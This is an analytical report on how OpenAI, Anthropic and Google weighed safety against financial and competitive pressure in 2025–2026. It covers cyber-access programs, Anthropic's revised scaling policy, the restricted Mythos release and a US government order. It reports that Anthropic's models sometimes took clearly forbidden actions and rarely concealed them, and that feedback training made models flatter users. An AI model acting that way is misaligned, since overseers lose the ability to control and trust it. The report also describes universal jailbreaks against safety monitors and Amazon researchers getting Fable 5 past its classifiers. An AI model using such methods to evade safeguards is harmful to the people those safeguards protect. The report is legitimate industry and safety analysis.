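In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced deals for computing power worth more than a trillion dollars. Over the next six months it postponed and then shelved an erotic mode for ChatGPT, and it limited who could use its newest models for hacking. It also released GPT-5.2, its main model, ten days after Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google, although some employees had reportedly asked for more time. These decisions are easier to compare than decisions at different companies because one company made them all under the same financial commitments.

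### The contracts of autumn 2025

OpenAI needed more chips. It staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had "run out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. RTÉ reported that OpenAI restructured in late October and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply the company's computing. OpenAI could then buy more freely from others.

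| Partner | Amount | Term | What OpenAI buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Five years from 2027 | 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not announced | Cloud computing |
| Amazon | $38 billion | Seven years from November 2025 | Cloud computing on Nvidia chips |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Several contracts, the first for five years | Cloud computing on AI chips |
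| Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | About $540 billion | Several years | Chips and related hardware |

The Oracle terms come from IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), the Microsoft figure from Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, and the Amazon figure from OpenAI (2025). Venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put OpenAI's spending commitments through 2035 at $1.15 trillion. The figure for the three chipmakers is that total minus the four cloud contracts.

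*OpenAI signs massive AI compute deal with Amazon* reports that Altman gave a total of $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of computing, or about $47 billion per gigawatt. The Decoder reported that OpenAI executives had estimated around $50 billion per gigawatt, so Altman's figure looks more like the cost of building everything OpenAI wanted than the sum of the deals it had signed.

The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the spending was binding. The four cloud contracts add up to about $610 billion, close to the $665 billion in purchase commitments reported early in 2026. This suggests that the cloud contracts made up most of the firm commitments and that much of the chip spending was still only planned. Nvidia's deal, for example, began as a letter of intent. Some suppliers were also helping OpenAI pay. Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which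 OpenAI could spend on Nvidia's chips, and AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 10% of AMD's shares for a cent each.

Even the firm part was enormous for OpenAI, which expected $20 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Fortune, and might lose about $10 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments". Altman said that becoming profitable was "not in my top-10 concerns".

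Most of the money OpenAI had committed was not due yet. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, three times OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue, but doesn't start until 2027. The Amazon contract averages $5.4 billion a year, and SoftBank's final payment to OpenAI arrived in December. That winter, OpenAI therefore needed to convince investors that it could pay later. Reuters had reported that it was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and a rival with a better model threatened that plan more directly than the bills did.

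### The adult mode

In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults" and allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI missed that date and then a second target, the first quarter of 2026. On March 26, 2026 it confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely, a day after the Financial Times first reported the decision, according to an AFP report, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

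The first problem was keeping children out. OpenAI had chosen to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT instead of asking everyone for identification. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that as of December 11 the company had only begun testing this system in some countries, and that Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said it was still working on recognizing teenagers without misidentifying adults. The error rate in internal tests was about 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

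If that rate applied equally to minors, the system would treat 100,000 of every million teenage users as adults. OpenAI could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood, but it would then lock out more adults. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely* reports that adults complained of being misclassified after the system began rolling out in January, and that OpenAI let them correct the mistake through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI could have required the same check of anyone who wanted the adult mode, though some customers would have refused. The system's errors alone therefore don't explain why OpenAI gave up on a launch date.

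The advisers were also concerned about adults. They warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy emotional attachments, with serious effects on mental health, and one said ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths, and that same week it told investors they were among the main risks to its business. When its engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

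Particle.news reported that OpenAI also ranked core upgrades above the adult mode. In the week it shelved the adult mode, OpenAI closed its video app Sora, and a planned $1 billion investment from Disney fell through. TechSpot described shelving the adult mode and closing Sora as part of a move toward business products and away from what OpenAI called "side quests". Publicly, OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product.

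OpenAI has published no forecast of what the adult mode would have earned. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had told the company the mode had "relatively small upside" and wasn't worth the risk to its reputation. A million extra subscribers at $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year, or a little over 1% of OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue. At a hoped-for valuation of $1 trillion, a scandal that reduced the company's value by 0.024% would cancel out a year of those sales.

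Contrary to the leverage thesis, some of OpenAI's financial backers argued against this release because they thought the feature could damage the company by more than it would earn. Concern for franchise value made them cautious, but it did so because the revenue at stake was small. The same investors could reach the opposite conclusion about a model that most of OpenAI's customers were waiting for.

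### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's models were improving quickly at hacking. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of security-competition puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, solved 76% in November. On December 10, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and announced a program to give defenders better access than everyone else. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main concern was how long the models could now work on their own (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*).

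OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for hacking, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack, and called the rating a precaution. OpenAI opened its access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, the same day. OpenAI's system card and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describe how it screened users:

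1. The user logs in to a paid ChatGPT account. This is enough to use the model for programming and, by default, for a good deal of security work.
2. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords, and to give only partial help with risky requests that could serve either attack or defense.
3. A fast program checks whether the conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model judges whether the content is low-risk, high-risk or plainly harmful.
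4. OpenAI may pass a risky request to GPT-5.2, which is less capable. It also keeps a record of risky behavior for each account. Staff review some serious cases, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the user.
5. Someone who often does high-risk work must verify their identity to keep the advanced abilities. Researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to a separate program that is by invitation only.
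6. OpenAI continues to monitor verified users, who lose access if they repeatedly seek help with harmful actions.

Anyone with a paid plan could use the model for ordinary programming on the first day, so the controls were mild for most customers. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, nevertheless called them unusually tight. The main commercial restriction was on the API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software and run it automatically at scale. OpenAI withheld the model from the API until February 24, 19 days after launch, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

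The 19-day delay probably cost OpenAI little. At $20 billion a year, its entire revenue over that time would have been about $1 billion. Only API customers had to wait, and they could still pay for the previous programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said it staggered the launch for safety, but a shortage of chips could also have been a reason, as it was with GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows what ordinary users couldn't do that spring. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in widely used web software. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a tool for detecting the flaw instead. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack and a practice server to try it on. It won't run the attack against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to a small group, will. OpenAI said this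 version was meant mainly to be more willing than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. OpenAI was therefore largely withholding permission to use an ability that the public model already had.

| Date | Change in access |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex goes to paying ChatGPT users but not to the API; OpenAI starts an invitation-only pilot for security professionals |
| January 14, 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex reaches the API |
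| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex goes to paying ChatGPT users; Trusted Access for Cyber opens |
| February 24 | GPT-5.3-Codex reaches the API |
| April 14 | OpenAI begins expanding the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams; the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5-Cyber goes to selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June 1 | Individuals who use the most permissive models must have stronger account security |
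| August 7 | OpenAI offers two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialized models |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the April expansion, and Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026) gives the May date. While OpenAI added tiers for specialists, it stopped making other developers wait for API access. It also rated GPT-5.4 as High, but released it to the API on March 5, and GPT-5.5 followed on April 24, about a day after its launch. OpenAI said its safeguards had improved enough to support broad release. This is plausible, but OpenAI dropped the delay even as its models became more capable, and competition for programmers would have favored the same change.

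OpenAI also launched GPT-5.3-Codex with known weaknesses in those safeguards. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past the monitor on many different requests. They found six that worked completely and 14 that worked in part. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of its test requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI judged that the hired testers' findings were "not blocking" and that it could fix the problems after launch. It reasoned that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that it could still catch and ban people who used them.

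The monitor also wrongly flagged many answers. On deliberately difficult examples, it caught 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. Some honest security researchers would therefore have run into blocks, and OpenAI accepted that inconvenience to catch more attackers.

OpenAI was less strict about its own use of the model. It disclosed in the system card that its monitoring of models inside the company worked only after the fact, and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. On the disputed question of whether the framework required such safeguards for this model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It admitted that its reading depended on the model's ability to work alone for long periods, for which it had no robust test. OpenAI thus settled the meaning of its rule in the document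 that announced the first model to which the rule might apply, and the reading it chose let the launch go ahead.

### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it outperformed OpenAI's best model on many tests. On December 1 Altman declared a code red and told employees to focus on improving OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Press reports before the launch said the company had planned it for later that month and moved it up because of competition.

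Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so that the company would have "more time to improve it", according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. That wording suggests a concern about quality, and the article mentions no dangerous test result or unfinished safety check. By contrast, testers of GPT-4o and o3 said they had too little time to look for dangers.

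But quality and safety can overlap in a chatbot. Inside Telecom's *OpenAI Races Ahead in a Code Red Push for GPT-5.2* reports that some staff were also worried about relying more on users' feedback. Training a model heavily on the answers people like can teach it to flatter them, and earlier versions of ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable as a result. Such agreement could harm someone who is delusional or suicidal. This concern was about how OpenAI trained its models, though, and the reports don't connect it to the request for more time.

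Simo told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). This must be largely true of the model itself, since a company can't train and test a major model in ten days, but the emergency may still have affected the launch date. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that OpenAI had declared code reds before, to make staff drop less important work and focus on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Neither remark addresses the report that employees had wanted to wait.

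During the code red, Altman also told staff to postpone plans for advertisements in ChatGPT, which would have helped pay the bills that critics worry about. OpenAI put having the best model ahead of raising cash quickly, probably because customers, investors and a successful stock market listing all depended on it. Its financial obligations may have made that goal more urgent, but the code red followed Google's launch, and no large payment was about to fall due.

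### What waited and what did not

OpenAI postponed a feature that threatened its reputation and restricted one kind of use of its programming models, but it kept releasing its main models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 all appeared within about four and a half months. The High rating led OpenAI to limit access to some abilities without holding back the whole model. This fits the idea that OpenAI is cautious when it has little to lose by it.

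But the record only suggests that pattern. OpenAI also postponed the advertisements, which were neither especially dangerous nor limited to a few specialists. A simpler rule would be that the company postponed whatever didn't help it keep up with Google. That explains the advertisements and much of what happened to the adult mode, but not the 19 days without API access, which safety explains better.

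The comparison also lacks the most informative case, a main model with alarming test results shortly before an important launch. Nothing published about GPT-5.2 shows that it was such a case, so its release is not evidence of whether OpenAI would have delayed a launch for safety. GPT-5.3-Codex came closer, and OpenAI released it with safeguards that testers had already broken, though the company's framework permitted this.

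Outsiders would also miss some delays to main models. OpenAI announced a release month for the adult mode, so everyone could see when it was late. It gave no public date for GPT-5.2, so if executives had already given the safety team two extra weeks in November, outsiders might not have known.

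## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public because the model was so good at hacking. For the next nine weeks, only selected organizations could use it. Anthropic then began selling the public a successor with extra safeguards. Anthropic had kept its most capable model from nearly all of its customers, while OpenAI had mostly restricted particular uses of its new models that spring.

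Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, even though many customers would have paid for the product. But six weeks earlier it had weakened its written promise to stop work on any model it could not make safe.

### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy has been Anthropic's safety framework since September 2023. Under its original rules, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to protect it with a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

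Until May 2025, Anthropic used the basic level, ASL-2, for all its models. It trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarded their parameters against opportunistic thieves. It introduced the stricter ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4, mainly because the model might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Security under ASL-3 has to withstand more sophisticated attackers, though not governments.

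Anthropic described this as a precaution, since it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter level. But the rule required ASL-3 for any model that Anthropic could not show to be well below the threshold. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

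On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a promise to delay but makes it depend on what competitors do. Press reports nonetheless described the change as the end of the promise to pause. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

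| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
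| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy's list. It covers the case that the other three leave out, which is probably the most likely one. "Highly capable" is also a high bar, since it means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

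Anthropic still says what it thinks every developer should do at each level of danger, but it now calls this a recommendation to the industry and says it "cannot commit" to following it alone. It separately lists what it plans to do regardless of others, including keeping safeguards against biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks other developers create anyway, both the board and the trust that elects most of the board's members must approve.

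OpenAI's framework also lets the company take competitors into account, but it has a different default when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or are being careful, so uncertainty favors going ahead.

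Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put economic growth and competitiveness first. Third, no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

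The promise to pause was meant for a situation in which the highest levels were difficult to meet, so that difficulty is an odd reason to drop it. Uncertainty about the tests does not require a weaker rule either, because the old rule dealt with uncertainty by requiring the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's better argument is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

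Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It had put ASL-3 in place at "reasonable costs", and it rewrote the rule before reaching safety levels where following it might be ruinous. It did not mention its bills, so the revision is direct evidence of pressure from competitors rather than from suppliers. But a long pause would be especially hard for a company that has to keep paying for its chips.

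Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its employees on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. The model had shown signs of unusual ability during training, and for the first time Anthropic delayed a model's wide internal use for 24 hours to check whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's leaders therefore probably knew a much stronger model was coming when they finished revising the policy, though nothing published shows that this knowledge led to the revision.

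Over the following weeks, Anthropic's security researchers tested the model and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Mozilla also used both models to look for flaws in the code of its Firefox browser, according to Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026).

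| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known flaws in Firefox | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source programs in which the model took full control, with one run at each of about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| Security flaws that Mozilla fixed after using the model | 22 | 271 |

Finding a flaw helps a defender as much as an attacker, but only an attacker urgently needs a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and have one the next morning.

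Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work, which are also what most of Anthropic's customers pay for. Anthropic therefore couldn't easily sell those improvements without the hacking skill. It had to find a way to block some requests or withhold the whole model.

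Outsiders could check only a little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published short codes computed from some of its reports, so that anyone could later confirm that those reports already existed in April. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's findings, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

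The public first heard about Mythos in late March, when a draft announcement leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributed the leak to human error and a badly configured publishing system. The draft warned of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic was therefore already worried about hacking before the leak, although the draft was also written as publicity.

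### A restriction that no rule required

The new policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, as the company said in a footnote to the model's system card. The policy's four thresholds concern known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not hacking. Anthropic also judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could not yet speed up AI research enough to count as "highly capable", so the remaining promises to delay did not apply either.

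The decision is better evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold back because the company was not just following a rule. But it is also less reassuring about the future, because a company that restrains itself at its own discretion can decide differently next time, when its finances may be worse, without having to explain a broken promise.

Anthropic also restricted only sales of the model. Its staff had been using the model for six weeks by the time of the announcement, and the company could benefit from the model's programming skill while rivals could not. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged rare cases in which its models had taken clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide having done so. It judged the danger of internal use to be very low, but higher than before.

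### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing, which was meant to let the maintainers of important software repair it before similar models became widely available. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations also received access. By June, several hundred had access, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

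Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised participants up to $100 million in free usage credits for Claude Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Glasswing was a restricted sale as well as a safety measure, because participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus.

Anthropic said it hoped to eventually offer models of this class to everyone, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

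### Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to organizations that already had access to Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If they detect one of three subjects, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers, and the user is told about the switch. Otherwise, the full model answers.

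- In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover finding and exploiting flaws as well as other stages of an attack, such as moving through a network after breaking in. They also block many requests that a defender might make.
- In biology and chemistry, they cover most requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough.
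- They also look for distillation by competitors who want to copy the model.

Anthropic reported that the switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between customers, since a biologist might see the switch all day while an accountant might never see it. Fortune (2026) also reported complaints about limits on what AI researchers could do with Fable 5.

Anthropic now required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It said this had "real costs" with customers, and Mowshowitz later gave concern about data retention as one reason for Anthropic's slow third quarter.

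In testing before the launch, outside hackers invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. By comparison, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February although testers had found several universal jailbreaks.

Anthropic still moved quickly, going from having no adequate safeguards to selling the model to everyone in nine weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) drew attention to this speed. It was possible partly because Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. Anthropic also accepted overly broad filters so that it could release the model sooner. Commercial pressure may have shaped the safeguards in this way, but the filters erred on the side of caution, to the disadvantage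 of customers with harmless questions.

### The government's order

Three days after the launch, the US government forced Fable 5 off the market. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company was cutting off every customer to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately.

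A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted, so its exact legal basis and reasoning are hard to assess.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026).

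Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It later tested other models and found that much weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had shared the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

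The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after about 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

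None of these 19 days counts as voluntary restraint. If Sacks's account is right, the episode is slight evidence against restraint, because Anthropic declined to withdraw a model that was already earning money. The published evidence suggests it had good technical reasons to decline, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. A company with less to lose might also have taken the model down for a few days while it checked.

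### What nine weeks of restricted sale cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up between April 7 and June 9, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. First-half revenue of $16.28 billion and growth of 144% between the first and second quarters imply about $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Spread evenly over the quarter, that is about $8 billion for the nine weeks.

Suppose Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on general sale on April 7, and its customers would have moved some of their spending from Opus to the new model. If they had bought as many tokens as before at twice the Opus price, which Anthropic later charged for Fable 5, that part of their spending would have doubled. At the preview price, the same tokens would have cost five times as much as on Opus, though fewer customers would have paid that price.

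| Assumption | Extra revenue over nine weeks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has no spare chips, and Mythos earns no more per chip than Opus | About zero |
| 10% of spending moves to Mythos, at twice the price of Opus | $0.8 billion |
| 5% of spending moves, at five times the price | $1.6 billion |
| 25% of spending moves, at twice the price | $2.0 billion |

A reasonable guess is therefore between nothing and $2 billion. This estimate leaves out customers whom Anthropic might have won from competitors or lost to them. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that Anthropic regained first place in a leading ranking only about a week before Fable 5 appeared. For part of the spring, then, its customers could find a better model elsewhere, which is some reason to think that some customers switched.

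Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year, or roughly 15% of its revenue. At that rate, $100 million of free credits would take about $15 million of computing power. But if Anthropic was so short of chips that it had to turn away paying customers to honor the credits, their true cost was closer to $100 million.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, so losing $1 billion or $2 billion would have been noticeable but would not have endangered the company. It was bringing in more cash than it spent, its revenue was growing faster than ever, and investors were eager to put in more money. The restricted release of Mythos is good evidence that Anthropic would give up substantial sales, but it doesn't show what the company would do if it needed those sales to pay its suppliers.

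### Chips, publicity and favor

A shortage of computing power could also explain the restriction. Anthropic was clearly short of computing power in spring 2026. When it launched Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions only until June 22 and said it would extend this access, or restore it later, if capacity allowed. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use it for up to half of their weekly limits, and only for a week. The high price of Mythos Preview may also mean that it needed many chips to run.

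But a company that is short of chips normally raises prices or makes customers wait. A shortage gives it no reason to choose buyers by whether they defend important software, or to give away $100 million worth of usage. Anthropic also spent far more on computing for research than on serving customers, so it could have shifted some of that capacity to customers if sales had been its priority.

The best evidence that a chip shortage wasn't Anthropic's only reason for restricting Mythos came in June. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has safeguards, to any business that paid by use, but kept Mythos 5, which lacks them, for selected partners. The two are the same model at the same price and presumably need about the same computing power for each answer, so a chip shortage can't explain the difference in access. In September Anthropic still limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted organizations,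 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A shortage may have made the restriction easier in April, when no version was on general sale, by reducing the sales that Anthropic had to give up.

Anthropic said in the system card that it restricted Mythos Preview because the model's hacking skills, if widely available, could help attackers as well as defenders. It openly discussed capacity when it limited subscriptions in June, but did not give capacity as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

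Publicity is another possible motive. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. People had accused OpenAI of the same thing over GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought the comparison unfair because OpenAI had acted on a general worry about a new technology, whereas Mythos could have given attackers usable exploits for almost all important software.

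Mozilla's results support him. It fixed more than twelve times as many flaws after using Mythos Preview as after using Opus 4.6, and it had no obvious reason to invent 271 flaws in its own browser. Expert Insights reported that some critics remained unconvinced, and Mozilla's technology chief said that the model had found no kind of flaw that a human expert couldn't. That makes the danger less novel, but no less serious. Attackers with enough expert time could always find such flaws, and Mythos greatly reduced how much of it they would need. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but selling the model without safeguards would have been a real risk.

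Anthropic may also have wanted to please important customers and the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three cloud companies it depends on most, received early access to a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvao, 2026) called the arrangement a departure from how companies had released such models before.

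Anthropic had even more reason to improve its relations with Washington because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was discussing the model with US officials and presented the project as a way to help democracies stay ahead. A reckless launch could have made the dispute much worse, so caution was also in Anthropic's political interest.

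If Anthropic did hope to gain favor, it had little success. In June the government ordered it to cut off its best models, based on a report from Amazon, one of the partners Anthropic had favored. That doesn't settle what Anthropic wanted in April, when it could not have known how the government or Amazon would act.

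## Google's limited releases and late safety reports, 2025 and 2026

Google held back several products in 2025 and 2026, but most of them were specialized. It kept Gemini 4 Argon, its most important model of 2026, from the public for only 13 days, and in 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing any safety report on it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, pays for most of its AI out of the profits from search, YouTube and cloud computing, and could easily survive a late model. If financial pressure makes AI companies less careful, Google should therefore be more careful than OpenAI or Anthropic.

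### What Alphabet can afford

In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet's operations brought in $48.4 billion of cash, about twice its $24 billion of capital spending on buildings and equipment. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a year later, capital spending had more than doubled to $51.4 billion, mostly for AI, while cash from operations had fallen to $42.3 billion. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative for the second quarter in a row.

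Alphabet's cash from operations still covered about 96% of its capital spending over the first nine months of 2026, but the company raised far more than it needed to cover the rest. In the third quarter alone, it sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet expects capital spending to reach $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's rate, its operations would supply only about $170 billion a year, so it will probably need a great deal of outside money in 2027.

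Alphabet has also committed more money than either of its rivals. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, some running past 2031. The companies may not count the same things as commitments, but the differences in their commitments relative to revenue are large.

| Company | Commitments | Annualized revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Years of revenue committed |
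|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $1.08 trillion | $510 billion | About 2 |
| Anthropic | $895 billion | $68 billion | About 13 |
| OpenAI | $665 billion (early 2026) | $40 billion | About 17 |

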